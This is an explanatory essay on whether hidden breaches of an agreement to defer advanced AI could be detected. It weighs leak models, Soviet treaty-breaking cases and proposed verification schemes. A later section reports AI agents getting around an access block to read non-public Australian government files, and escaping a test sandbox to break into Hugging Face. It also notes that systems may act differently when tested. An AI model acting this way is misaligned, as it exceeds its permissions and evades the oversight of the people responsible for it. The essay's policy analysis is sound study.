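- PRISM, an internet surveillance programme at the US National Security Agency (NSA), with 30,000 staff and six years of secrecy, gave about 4.1 leaks per million insiders a year.
- The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, gave 4.2 per million, from 6,700 staff and 25 years.
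- Misleading forensic work at the FBI, with 500 staff and six years, gave 245 per million.

He used the lowest rate, to favour secret-keepers. Even so, a secret can have at most 1,257 insiders if the risk of exposure is to stay below 5 per cent for ten years, and 125 for a century.

Biopreparat is a fair test of Grimes's rate, because he did not use it to set that rate. The table applies his lowest rate from March 1975 to October 1989. The staff figures are Alibek's, and Issues in Science and Technology reports those for scientists and engineers and for the whole programme. For the smallest group, the calculation assumes that the share of staff with the highest clearance was the same across the agency as at Vector, where it was 30 in 4,200.

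| Who counts as an insider | Number | Chance of exposure by October 1989 | Years until exposure is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with the highest clearance | about 230 | 1% | over 700 |
| Biopreparat's scientists and engineers | 9,000 | 41% | 19 |
| All Biopreparat staff | 32,000 | 83% | 5.7 |
| The whole programme | 70,000 | 97% | 2.8 |

The row for all Biopreparat staff is closest to Grimes's method, since he counted everyone at the NSA. It gives nearly the six years that PRISM stayed secret, because the two organisations were about the same size. Biopreparat kept its secret for more than twice as long. Under the model, the chance of that was 17 per cent, which is low but doesn't refute the model.

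The assumed number of insiders matters much more. Even the staff numbers are uncertain, as the Federation of American Scientists' page *Biological Weapons* gives only a range of 25,000 to 32,000 people for the whole programme, and neither clearance nor employment shows who knew. Zilinskas writes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn of high-level decisions, but that its scientists picked up some of the plans from military colleagues at work or in relaxed moments. The number who knew enough to expose the programme must lie between 230 and 32,000, and across that range the model's result varies from 1 to 83 per cent.

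Robbins (2017) raised the same objection to Grimes's own cases in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, pointing out that PRISM might have had only hundreds or even tens of insiders. With 300 insiders, the same six years would give a leak rate 100 times higher. At that rate, a secret held by the 230 people with the highest clearance would have a 50% chance of exposure after about 7½ years. Overcounting insiders in both organisations largely cancels out, but only if they shared their secrets in similar ways.

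Robbins also noticed that some of Grimes's curves showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling over time, which is impossible. Grimes had used a formula for a constant number of insiders in cases where insiders died or left. His *Correction* (2016) adds up the risk year by year, and his results for constant numbers, including the formula above, did not change. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), the economist Richard Tol added that statistical models with changing probabilities had existed since 1972.

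The most detailed critic is the philosopher Kurtis Hagen, who thinks scholars dismiss conspiracy theories too readily. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) argues that secrets often survive leaks. A technician at AT&T alleged in 2006 that the telephone company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees also raised alarms. Little happened until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. The Soviet programme fits this criticism well, since it stayed secret for ten years after the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

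Hagen also objects that Grimes started the Tuskegee clock in 1947, when penicillin had become an effective treatment, although officials had been deceiving the men since 1932. Counting all 40 years lowers that case's leak rate to about 2.6 per million, below Grimes's most cautious rate. Biopreparat's chance of exposure by October 1989 then falls from 83 to 69 per cent. Hagen still accepts that, other things being equal, a secret with more insiders is more likely to come out.

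Even if the model is right, it is discouraging for a deferral agreement. Over 18 months, about 8,500 people could share a secret with less than a 5 per cent risk of exposure at Grimes's lowest rate, and about 140 at the FBI rate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, perhaps hundreds of whom are critical to the most advanced work. A hidden project of 300 people would have between a 0.2 and a 10 per cent chance of exposure in 18 months, depending on the rate. The draft would offer whistleblowers asylum and money, in effect to raise r.

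### Where the formulas fail

All these calculations treat p, or r, as constant. When Grimes (2021) reused his model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, he called the process "memoryless", meaning that a secret kept for 30 years is as likely to come out next year as a new one. But the risk of exposure for Soviet secrets rose sharply when the state weakened and insiders could travel and speak. Technology changes the risk too. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* links the chance of detection to an index of the gap between technology for finding and technology for hiding. The chance is 50 per cent when the index is zero and, on the paper's settings, reaches 90 per cent when the index is about 5.5.

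A cheat may not know p either, but each year without exposure is evidence that p is low. Suppose it thinks p is equally likely to be 2 or 30 per cent, an average of 16. After five years without exposure, the lower value looks much more likely, and the average falls to about 6 per cent. A penalty of seven years' gains would have been enough to deter cheating in the first year, but by the sixth year the penalty would need to be nearly 16 years' gains, so cheating is easiest to deter before it starts.

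Insiders' decisions to leak are also not independent, although Grimes's formula assumes they are. The same security service watched everyone at Biopreparat, and the same political collapse freed them, so leaks were likely to cluster. At Grimes's lowest rate, 32,000 insiders would produce about 1.9 leaks on average in 14½ years. If leaks came separately, the chance of no leaks would be about one in six. If they came three at a time, it would be more than one in two.

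The estimates of p for the two Soviet cases have another weakness, which is that researchers can study only secrets that came out. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this problem in Grimes's data to judging toupees only by the bad ones, because those are the ones people notice. A simple estimate of p is the number of exposures divided by the total years of hidden cheating, so two exposures in 59½ years give 3.4 per cent a year. Adding three imaginary governments that each cheated for 30 years without being caught lowers the estimate to 1.3 per cent. Adding instead five that were each caught after a year raises it to 11 per cent. Historians write little about cheats who were caught quickly and nothing about those who were never caught, so p could be higher or lower than 3.4 per cent.

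## Whether secret breaches of an AI deferral agreement could be seen

The chance of catching a cheat depends heavily on what the parties have agreed to put off. Satellites can photograph the building full of chips needed to train a very large AI system, but a government could give an AI system command of its air defences at a single meeting without anyone outside the room knowing.

### What the parties might agree to put off

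Most proposals set a compute threshold for training, a number of arithmetic operations above which nobody may train a system, because systems trained with more compute tend to be more capable. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four name an outright limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The lowest comes from the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A training run at that limit needs a thousandth of the chip time of a run at the highest, so it fits in a much smaller building. A party would breach the agreement by training above the limit in a hidden data centre, or in a declared one that it reported as being used for other work.

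The parties might also delay letting AI systems do AI research because they fear that progress would outrun human supervision. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a halt would have to cover research as well as chips, since better methods get more out of the same compute. A company would breach such a rule if its systems invented and tested new training methods while it reported ordinary product work. The evidence would be prompts, code and experiment logs on the company's own computers.

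A state might promise not to let AI systems choose military targets or decide court cases without a person's approval. It could secretly break that promise by updating the software and telling officers or officials to approve whatever the system proposes, which would leave the weapon or the courtroom looking the same as before.

Lasting commitments, such as giving AI systems the right to own property or claiming resources in space, are different because they only work if they are public. Courts cannot apply a right they don't know about, and a claim to part of the Moon means little until other governments hear of it. But a government could prepare the law or claim in secret, or promise it privately to a company, and announce it before other governments could respond.

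The table runs roughly from the most visible breach to the least.

| What the parties put off | What a secret breach would be | What traces it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Training above a threshold | A run in a large undeclared data centre | Cooling plant, steady power use, chip orders, builders and suppliers |
| Training above a threshold | An unreported run in a declared data centre | Chip time that the declared work does not explain, site records, engineers |
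| Training above a threshold | A run spread over several sites | Partial records at each site, which someone has to put together |
| AI systems doing AI research | Research disguised as product work | Prompts, code, logs, and models that improve for no declared reason |
| AI systems doing AI research | Small experiments with new ideas | Notes, code and a few people |
| Military authority for AI | Officers sign what the system has decided | Software versions, orders, records of exercises |
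| Governmental authority for AI | Officials approve every proposal | Decision records and the officials themselves |
| Legal status for AI, or claims in space | An unannounced plan or private promise | Drafts and a few people's memories |

Researchers still disagree about when the leaders of the Soviet biological weapons programme decided to expand it and who took part in the decision. This shows how little trace a decision can leave, so an agreement that forbids governments to decide something is much harder to check than one that forbids them to act on the decision.

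### How ready the checks are

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet had formal peer review, studied rules on activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. They divide the job of checking such rules into four tasks. Verifiers have to confirm that

- the declared work took place as declared
- the declared work obeys the rules
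- known data centres do no undeclared work
- nobody has a large hidden stock of chips.

They propose six largely independent layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Intelligence agencies would use national technical means, such as satellites and intercepted communications, to watch another state without its consent.

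Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research first. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, found that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They rated checks on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after those five years.

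| Check | What it does | How ready it is | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections with chip counts and cameras | Show that declared chips stay where they are | Usable at once, if governments grant access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Chip accounting from the factory onwards | Follows each new chip to a monitored site | Feasible now for new chips, harder for existing ones | Koopmanschap and Barten |
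| Satellite images and power data | Find large data centres | Usable now, but weak for small sites | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Sensors and data taps beside the chips | Compare what chips do with what the owner declared | Technical problems unsolved, and possibly millions of devices to make and install | Baker and colleagues |
| Security features inside the chips | Keep a tamper-evident record of what the chips ran | Current versions probably hackable, and insecure chips may need replacing | Baker and colleagues |
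| A tamper-proof processor attached to each chip | Checks or limits what the chip does | Under two years to design and test one version, which could fit existing chips | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Let staff reveal a breach | Ready, but nobody knows how well they would work | Baker and colleagues |

Chip accounting is feasible because few companies make the essential parts. Three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and one, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt the production of new chips as a last resort.

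All these estimates come from people who want verification to succeed, and nobody has tried the technical checks against a determined state. Even the optimistic estimate of two years for the hardware is longer than an 18-month agreement, so if governments signed one soon, they would have to rely on inspections, chip records, satellites and people.

This matters because the layers are meant to cover for one another. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 30 per cent chance of catching a breach during the agreement, independently of the others. With *n* layers,

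chance of detection = 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

Six layers would give an 88 per cent chance of detection, just short of the 90 per cent that the International Atomic Energy Agency aims for with nuclear material. But whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work depend partly on the same staff, and a security service that frightened them into silence could weaken all three at once. If those three layers count as one, the chance of detection falls to 76 per cent. If the technical layers are also removed, it falls to 30 per cent.

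A cheat can also choose which of the four tasks to defeat. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a whole system by its weakest task. If verifiers would catch 90 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, a sensible cheat would hide a data centre, so the system's real detection rate would be close to 20 per cent.

### Civilian cover in a data centre

Data centres are dual-use, like Biopreparat's factories. Visitors who could only walk around a data centre would learn roughly how many chips it held, but not whether the chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden system.

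Verifiers can repeat a computation, whereas an inspector at a Soviet vaccine plant could hardly have repeated last year's production to find out what the fermenters had made. A developer can store the code, data and intermediate results of a training run, and verifiers can rerun part of it to see whether they get the same result. A cover story would therefore have to match the computation as well as the building. Baker and colleagues list six things that can make an AI system's output differ between runs and offer a fairly simple remedy for each.

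Verifiers would need access to code and data that companies and armies guard closely, so the trade-off between transparency and security arises here too. Harack and colleagues propose easing it with a data centre that both sides have checked and trust, where verifiers could run their tests and learn little more than whether the other side had complied. Scher and Thiergart call that kind of infrastructure "a tall order".

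A laboratory could also describe forbidden work as research on AI safety, or on defending against other countries' systems, much as the Soviets used the "closed legend" that secret institutes were working on defence. Scher distinguishes banned research from controlled research, which laboratories may continue under monitoring, but leaves open where the line should run. Rerunning a laboratory's code would show what it did, but the parties could still argue about whether the agreement allowed it.

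### Who would pay the inspectors

Soviet whaling inspectors earned the same kinds of bonuses as the crews they were supposed to restrain. Scher suggests placing full-time auditors from an outside authority inside AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and they report to the regulator, not the plant.

Past arms treaties offer two main models for an AI inspectorate. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. States in two-party treaties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases, while treaties with many members used inspectors from an international body in 47 per cent of cases. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside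 a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Under either model, unlike in Soviet whaling, the inspectors do not work for the government they inspect.

The pay gap between inspectors and AI engineers could still cause problems. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They expect AI companies to try to hire the inspectors away. An inspector hoping for such a job would also have a reason not to offend the company, a milder form of the whaling inspector's conflict of interest.

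The same problem can arise in hardware. A security feature designed by the inspected country's own suppliers deserves about as much trust as an inspector employed by that country. This is one reason Baker and colleagues see advantages in placing devices beside the chips, since the devices could come from suppliers the verifier trusts.

Scher also lists a less demanding check, in which five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that their organisation does no forbidden research. He says it would fail against a highly competent adversary. Everyone's bonus on the *Dalniy Vostok* depended on the illegal catch, so a ministry could probably have easily found five people there to sign false statements.

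### Two sets of books

Soviet fleets kept true records for the ministry and sent false ones abroad. The equivalent check for AI is to add up what the chips could have done and subtract what their owner says they did:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours in use − chip-hours of declared work.

The calculation should give a result near zero for an honest data centre, but measurement error limits its precision. If the sensors were accurate to 5 per cent, the error at a site with 10,000 chips would equal the output of 500 chips running all the time, and the error grows with the size of the industry. Baker and colleagues therefore think sensors outside the chips suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

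Soviet whaling records also had to account for the oil and meat in the hold, which led officials to invent fin whale catches. Scher proposes a check that relies on a similar need for consistency. Researchers who secretly found a better training method would need many chips to get the full benefit, and most large groups of chips would be monitored. Reviewers could examine the code for training runs at monitored sites and ask about any method they had not seen before. The check would not detect a new method that was never used at a monitored site.

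Graeme Chittleborough found that humpbacks were dying at a rate the reported catches could not explain. Tests of finished AI systems could supply similar evidence, because a system that improved faster than the declared compute and permitted research could explain would suggest undeclared work. However, Chittleborough knew roughly how many whales die naturally, while AI researchers cannot yet reliably predict how much a given amount of compute or research will improve a system. Some systems also behave differently when they detect a test. Scher concludes that a surprising result could justify an investigation but could not prove a breach.

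### Staff who would know

Most of these checks become stronger if staff can compare their work with what their employer declares. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff read, in confidence, the parts of a declaration that concern their own work. This would have made a difference in the Soviet weapons programme, where Biopreparat's scientists said that nobody had told them of the treaty or shown them the government's statements about it.

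It would have made less difference on the whaling fleets, whose crews already knew about the illegal catch but needed a safe way to report it. Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person meetings between staff and verifiers, so that an employer could not easily cut off contact. They suggest paying rewards only when other evidence confirms a report, to discourage false accusations. A possible model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

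A fairly large number of people could notice a breach. Papers on three leading AI systems name 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many other potential witnesses, such as data-centre builders and maintenance workers. The draft treaty also mentions ventilation technicians and hardware vendors. According to the treaty, even a carefully compartmentalised state project would involve many people.

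David Robert Grimes's formula for leaks gives a secret shared by 1,254 people a 0.8 to 33 per cent chance of coming out within 18 months, depending on which of his leak rates is used. For an even chance of exposure, each person would need about a 490-in-a-million chance of leaking the secret each year, which is twice the highest rate Grimes found and about 120 times the lowest. To reach that rate, rewards, asylum and private meetings would have to make people far more willing to speak than insiders were in most of his cases.

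The draft treaty's supporters have one reason to hope that insiders would expose a secret project. They expect governments to sign only if fear of AI is already widespread, in which case some of the project's employees would probably share it. Few Soviet sailors had a similar fear that killing humpbacks would endanger humanity.

### Observers who would rather not know

Two AI powers could overlook each other's breaches without discussing it, much as Japanese observers kept quiet about the Soviet whale catch. If both were secretly letting AI systems do some forbidden research, each could lose by exposing the other. A third country that sold chips or rented data centres to the cheating country would have a commercial reason to stay quiet.

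Accusing another government is hard even under treaties that provide for it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that such inspections have historically not happened when a great power protected the violator. They propose that unusual patterns in chip use trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. A rule like that might have helped the International Whaling Commission, where Norwegian suspicions never reached the agenda.

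If cheating is rare, though, most automatic alarms would be false. The inspections they trigger would have to count as routine, or honest governments would soon want to abolish the rule. The international staff who ran the system would also need protection from the governments that paid for it.

### What weakens the checks over time

Verifiers would start without a complete list of existing chips. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch attributes another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these but think around a million could remain unaccounted for. They conclude that finding hidden chips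 is the part of verification most likely to fail.

Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over several sites. Smaller sites have less distinctive buildings, use less power and employ fewer people. Daley, who considers a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance, adds that dividing a run among firms or countries makes it harder to say who is responsible. Harack and colleagues assume that spread-out training will work almost as well as training in one place, so they extend their proposed checks to small data centres. This makes the system more robust but also more expensive and intrusive.

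More efficient algorithms weaken a compute threshold even if everybody obeys it. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. After 18 months, developers would need 35 per cent of the original amount, so a threshold meant to cover the same systems would have to fall by almost two thirds. Daley points out that systems can also gain abilities without a new training run, by using more compute when they answer questions. This favours short agreements over permanent ones, because the threshold has less time to become outdated.

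Research is much harder to monitor than training. An earlier study that Scher cites found that about half of the new methods used in two leading AI systems, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small. But some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would sometimes need more chips, which would make it easier to notice.

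Scher also estimates that making the forbidden research a crime would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of the earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The estimate probably applies better to private companies and academics than to a secret state project, since a government that ordered the work would not prosecute its own researchers.

AI systems may eventually replace many of the people who could expose a breach. Scher thinks that once systems can do AI research without human help, a secret project would need chips but few human experts. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, as managers or as staff who build and maintain data centres. Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI systems that refuse to help anyone violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but perhaps extremely difficult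 for more capable ones.

Detection also has to come before the cheater has gained its full advantage. Daley warns that a regime which discovers a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Honest whaling fleets could not undo the cheaters' catches, but they could reduce their own losses once they learned of the cheating. The parties to a deferral agreement may have no comparable remedy if they find out too late, so they would need checks during a training run as well as audits afterwards.

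### An honest report that took 84 days

Self-reporting can fail even when nobody sets out to deceive. In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, asked an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) a question about public spending on medicines. When an Australian government website blocked access to some information, the agent got around the restriction. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, it read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government said the agent had not reached any individual medical data.

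| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach while reviewing its models' behaviour | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency | 89 |
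| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese speaks about the breach in New York | 97 |

OpenAI attributed the month between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That is believable, since a company should know what happened before it alarms a government. But OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August, to a senior official rather than a public mailbox, and the details later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show officials in Canberra were also worried and lost time.

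The incident gives some support to self-reporting, because OpenAI, unlike the Soviet government, looked for its own failures and reported one that the victim had missed. But Australia depended entirely on the company's honesty, because Australian systems had not detected the intruder. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why.

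Eighty-four days would be about 15 per cent of an 18-month agreement. A company that broke such an agreement would also have more to lose by reporting the breach, since its report might bring penalties or end the agreement. The Australian delay is therefore probably closer to the best case than to the typical one.

No person at OpenAI is known to have ordered the break-in, and the company said its models "took actions we did not intend". An AI agent could similarly break a deferral agreement, for example by starting forbidden experiments while pursuing a permitted task. The developer's government could then declare compliance in good faith and be wrong. Under the test that Ivashchenko and Clapham apply to whale catches, this would count as an error until the developer learned of it. After that, the longer the developer kept quiet, the more its conduct would resemble secret cheating. Baker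 and colleagues suggest responding to unclear evidence in steps, from requests for clarification to focused investigations and temporary pauses in computing.

In another case that summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. ITPro reports that in September, about a week before the Australian case became public, OpenAI disclosed six other instances of misbehaviour by its agents. The public count of such incidents depends on how hard companies and victims look, so it is a poor guide to how many went unnoticed.

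A deferral agreement could at least set a deadline for reporting and name the official who must receive the report. The whaling convention had a deadline for catch returns, but that did not stop the Soviet Union from sending false ones.

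## Whether to agree to defer AI decisions when breaches may stay hidden

Reporting rules help only when the parties mean to be honest. A pessimist would refuse to sign any deferral agreement that a rival could break in secret, for these reasons:

1. A rival can take the deferred step without anyone noticing.
2. It will do so if the prize is large.
3. Whoever takes the step first settles the matter for everyone.
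4. An honest party therefore loses by waiting.

President Trump has stated the belief about going first most bluntly. When a reporter asked him in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also said winning would help deal with the risks.

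### How far the Soviet cases support the pessimist

A rival clearly can cheat undetected. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme from foreign governments for 14½ years and its true whale catches for 45 years. People hiding a breach of an 18-month agreement would have to keep the secret for much less time.

Soviet whaling fleets cheated to earn bonuses and meet plan targets, even though the industry was of doubtful value to the country. An honest party therefore can't assume that nobody will cheat just because a country would gain little from it. The officials who decide may still gain a lot.

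These cases don't support the claim that going first is decisive. After nearly two decades, the expanded weapons programme had added only four human diseases to the Soviet list of agents, and the whalers ran out of whales. But this is weak evidence about AI, since nobody expected whaling to give either side a decisive advantage in the Cold War.

People disagree about whether a lead in AI would be decisive. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks it would be dangerous for authoritarian states to gain that lead first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities the leader would lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a better model should outweigh factories, energy, alliances and engineers. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI system powerful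 enough to outweigh all of those. This last question matters most to the pessimist, because the race is worth winning only if the winner keeps control of what it has built.

If both sides' systems double in some measure of ability every four months, a six-month head start makes the leader's systems 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as capable by that measure. The ratio stays at 2.8 while both sides keep the same pace. To turn this lead into a decisive, permanent advantage, the leader must either improve faster than the follower or use it to stop the follower. Both are possible if AI systems take over AI research, since better systems would then produce the next ones sooner.

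Daley leaves open how much a lead in AI would matter. If neither side expects a small lead to last, both gain from warning each other of large training runs. If a large lead would be decisive, the side that is behind may welcome monitoring, but the leader has no reason to accept it. He thinks verification can't create a shared interest in restraint.

The claim about going first is often weaker for other deferred decisions. For example, a government that secretly gave an AI system command of its air defences would mainly change its own risks, and other governments could still decide not to do the same.

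### Agreements that parties kept

The two Soviet programmes are among the worst known breaches of any treaty, so they are a poor guide to how often governments cheat. Baker (2023) reviewed the nuclear agreements in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and found a better record. Almost all the states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have kept their promise not to make them. He found no clear violation of the treaties that limit nuclear tests.

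Baker also compared strong and weak systems of checks. The strongest widely used system for each type of nuclear treaty had no known major failure, and it caught the few serious violations that governments are known to have attempted. Under earlier systems, international inspectors concentrated on the nuclear sites that governments declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb before 1991 by using such sites, which persuaded governments to strengthen the inspections. All the known programmes that inspectors missed came to light, or ended, before they produced a weapon. This record can't include breaches that nobody has discovered.

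In other cases, breaches came to light quickly or happened openly. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, recount that Iran began secret nuclear work in the late 1990s and that an exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002. Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. After the United States left the deal in 2018, inspectors confirmed that Iran kept complying for a time, but it later cut back in response to renewed sanctions. In August 2022, Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The United States accused it of non-compliance five months later, and both countries said they would still respect the treaty's numerical limits.

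Strong inspection powers don't guarantee compliance. Syria used chemical weapons even though the treaty banning them has inspectors, and the other members could only suspend some of Syria's treaty rights.

Most of these agreements had checks of some kind, so they are weak evidence about a deferral that nobody can verify. The closest precedent is the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing, without inspections, while they negotiated a treaty. None of them is known to have tested in secret. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it set off dozens of bombs in about two months, including the largest ever exploded. A series of that size takes months to prepare, and Soviet scientists had prepared it in secret. President Kennedy said the following March that the United States would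 never again offer an uninspected moratorium.

The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on nuclear tests openly, but it had prepared in secret, which gave it a head start. The American government needed only two weeks to resume underground tests, so the advantage was far from decisive.

### What an honest party risks by signing

A government deciding whether to sign should compare an agreement that its rival secretly breaks with having no agreement, in which case the rival would do the same work openly and at full speed. Pessimists tend to compare the broken agreement with one that everybody keeps.

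Let a be what the honest party gains if both sides wait, compared with an open race. Let b be what it loses, on the same comparison, if it waits and the rival cheats. If q is the chance that the rival cheats, signing is worthwhile when

(1 − q)a > qb, or q < a ÷ (a + b).

If the gain a and the loss b are equal, signing makes sense when the chance of cheating is below 50 per cent. If the loss is nine times the gain, the chance must be below 10 per cent. Someone who expects a rival's lead to be permanent will think the loss is enormous. Someone who expects a race to end in AI systems that nobody controls will think the gain is enormous, and might sign even with a 90 per cent chance that the rival cheats. Much of the disagreement over unverified agreements is therefore about how dangerous AI is, and only part of it is about whether the other side is honest.

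The size of b depends on how much a secret project can achieve. Suppose it works at a fraction s of the speed of an open one, while the honest party continues some permitted work at a fraction h. Over 18 months the cheat gains

18 × (s − h) months of progress.

| Speed of the secret project | Honest party stops completely | Honest party works at a tenth of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 months | 16.2 months |
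| A third | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| A tenth | 1.8 months | 0 |

Any lead the honest party already has must be subtracted from these figures. If it was six months ahead at the start, a secret project running at a third of full speed would only catch up. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 per cent. Chinese cheating would therefore be less dangerous to the United States than American cheating would be to China, because a leader that cheats adds its secret progress to its existing lead.

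### Five ways to limit the risk

Governments can limit an agreement to what they can check, as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did in 1963 when they left underground tests out of their test ban treaty. Daley warns that deciding what can be checked is partly a political judgement. In his account, a government that fears spying restricts inspectors' access, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the spying problem worse. Better analysis software can make this cycle worse, because a program that detects a forbidden training run can also infer from the same data how fast a laboratory works.

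Baker prefers to begin with an incomplete system and widen it later. Nuclear inspections covered research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union also tried on-site inspections on medium-range missiles before accepting them for long-range ones. The article in The Korea Times goes further and puts the slowdown first, to allow time to develop ways of detecting covert development. The danger is that the agreement would be weakest in its first months, when nobody could check it.

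A second approach is to sign without good checks and rely on secrecy to slow and shrink any cheating. Biopreparat's history gives this some support, because compartmentalised work, cover stories and a ban on open discussion probably hindered its scientists. But the whaling fleets lost very little efficiency by cheating, since they only had to kill more whales and falsify the records afterwards. A secret training run in a declared data centre would be more like the whaling, while a project that had to hide its buildings and recruit scientists quietly would be more like Biopreparat.

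Honest parties can also keep a hedge, such as research on defending against the systems that everyone has promised not to build. The United States did defensive research on germ weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention allowed. The table shows how quickly modest permitted work reduces a cheat's advantage. But a rival may mistake the hedge for a breach. Soviet officials accused the United States of offensive work after visiting American laboratories, and Soviet institutes used defence as a cover story for their own. A government that opened its defensive work to the other side's observers would be easier to believe, though the observers would learn from it.

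Short, renewable terms limit how long a cheat can run ahead and give honest parties regular chances to leave. Daley also recommends short cycles so that parties can test monitoring tools together, because experts took two decades to develop checks for nuclear tests. But repeated renewal removes much of the protection. Five renewals turn 18 months into nine years, and if monitoring is weak, each clean record gives the parties little new reason for trust. The Soviet test series of 1961 also shows that a party can use the waiting time to prepare for its end.

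The remaining option is to defer only steps that others would see someone take, such as granting legal rights to AI systems or claiming part of the Moon. Governments could also defer the public release of an AI system, which customers would notice, without restricting its development. A party could still prepare in secret, as in 1961, so the agreement might require a notice period long enough for others to respond. Of the five options, this one is the safest against hidden cheating, but it does not cover secret research, which many people fear most.

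### Would China cheat?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has drafted a treaty that asks governments to put off artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One objection is that China always breaks its word and would start a secret project. In answering it, MIRI's researchers rely partly on the treaty's checks on chips and research, and partly on leaders' fear of superintelligence. They think leaders who believed it would probably kill everyone would accept intrusive inspections, pay for better ones, and threaten anyone who refused. The penalties would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could end in the destruction of a country's AI infrastructure.

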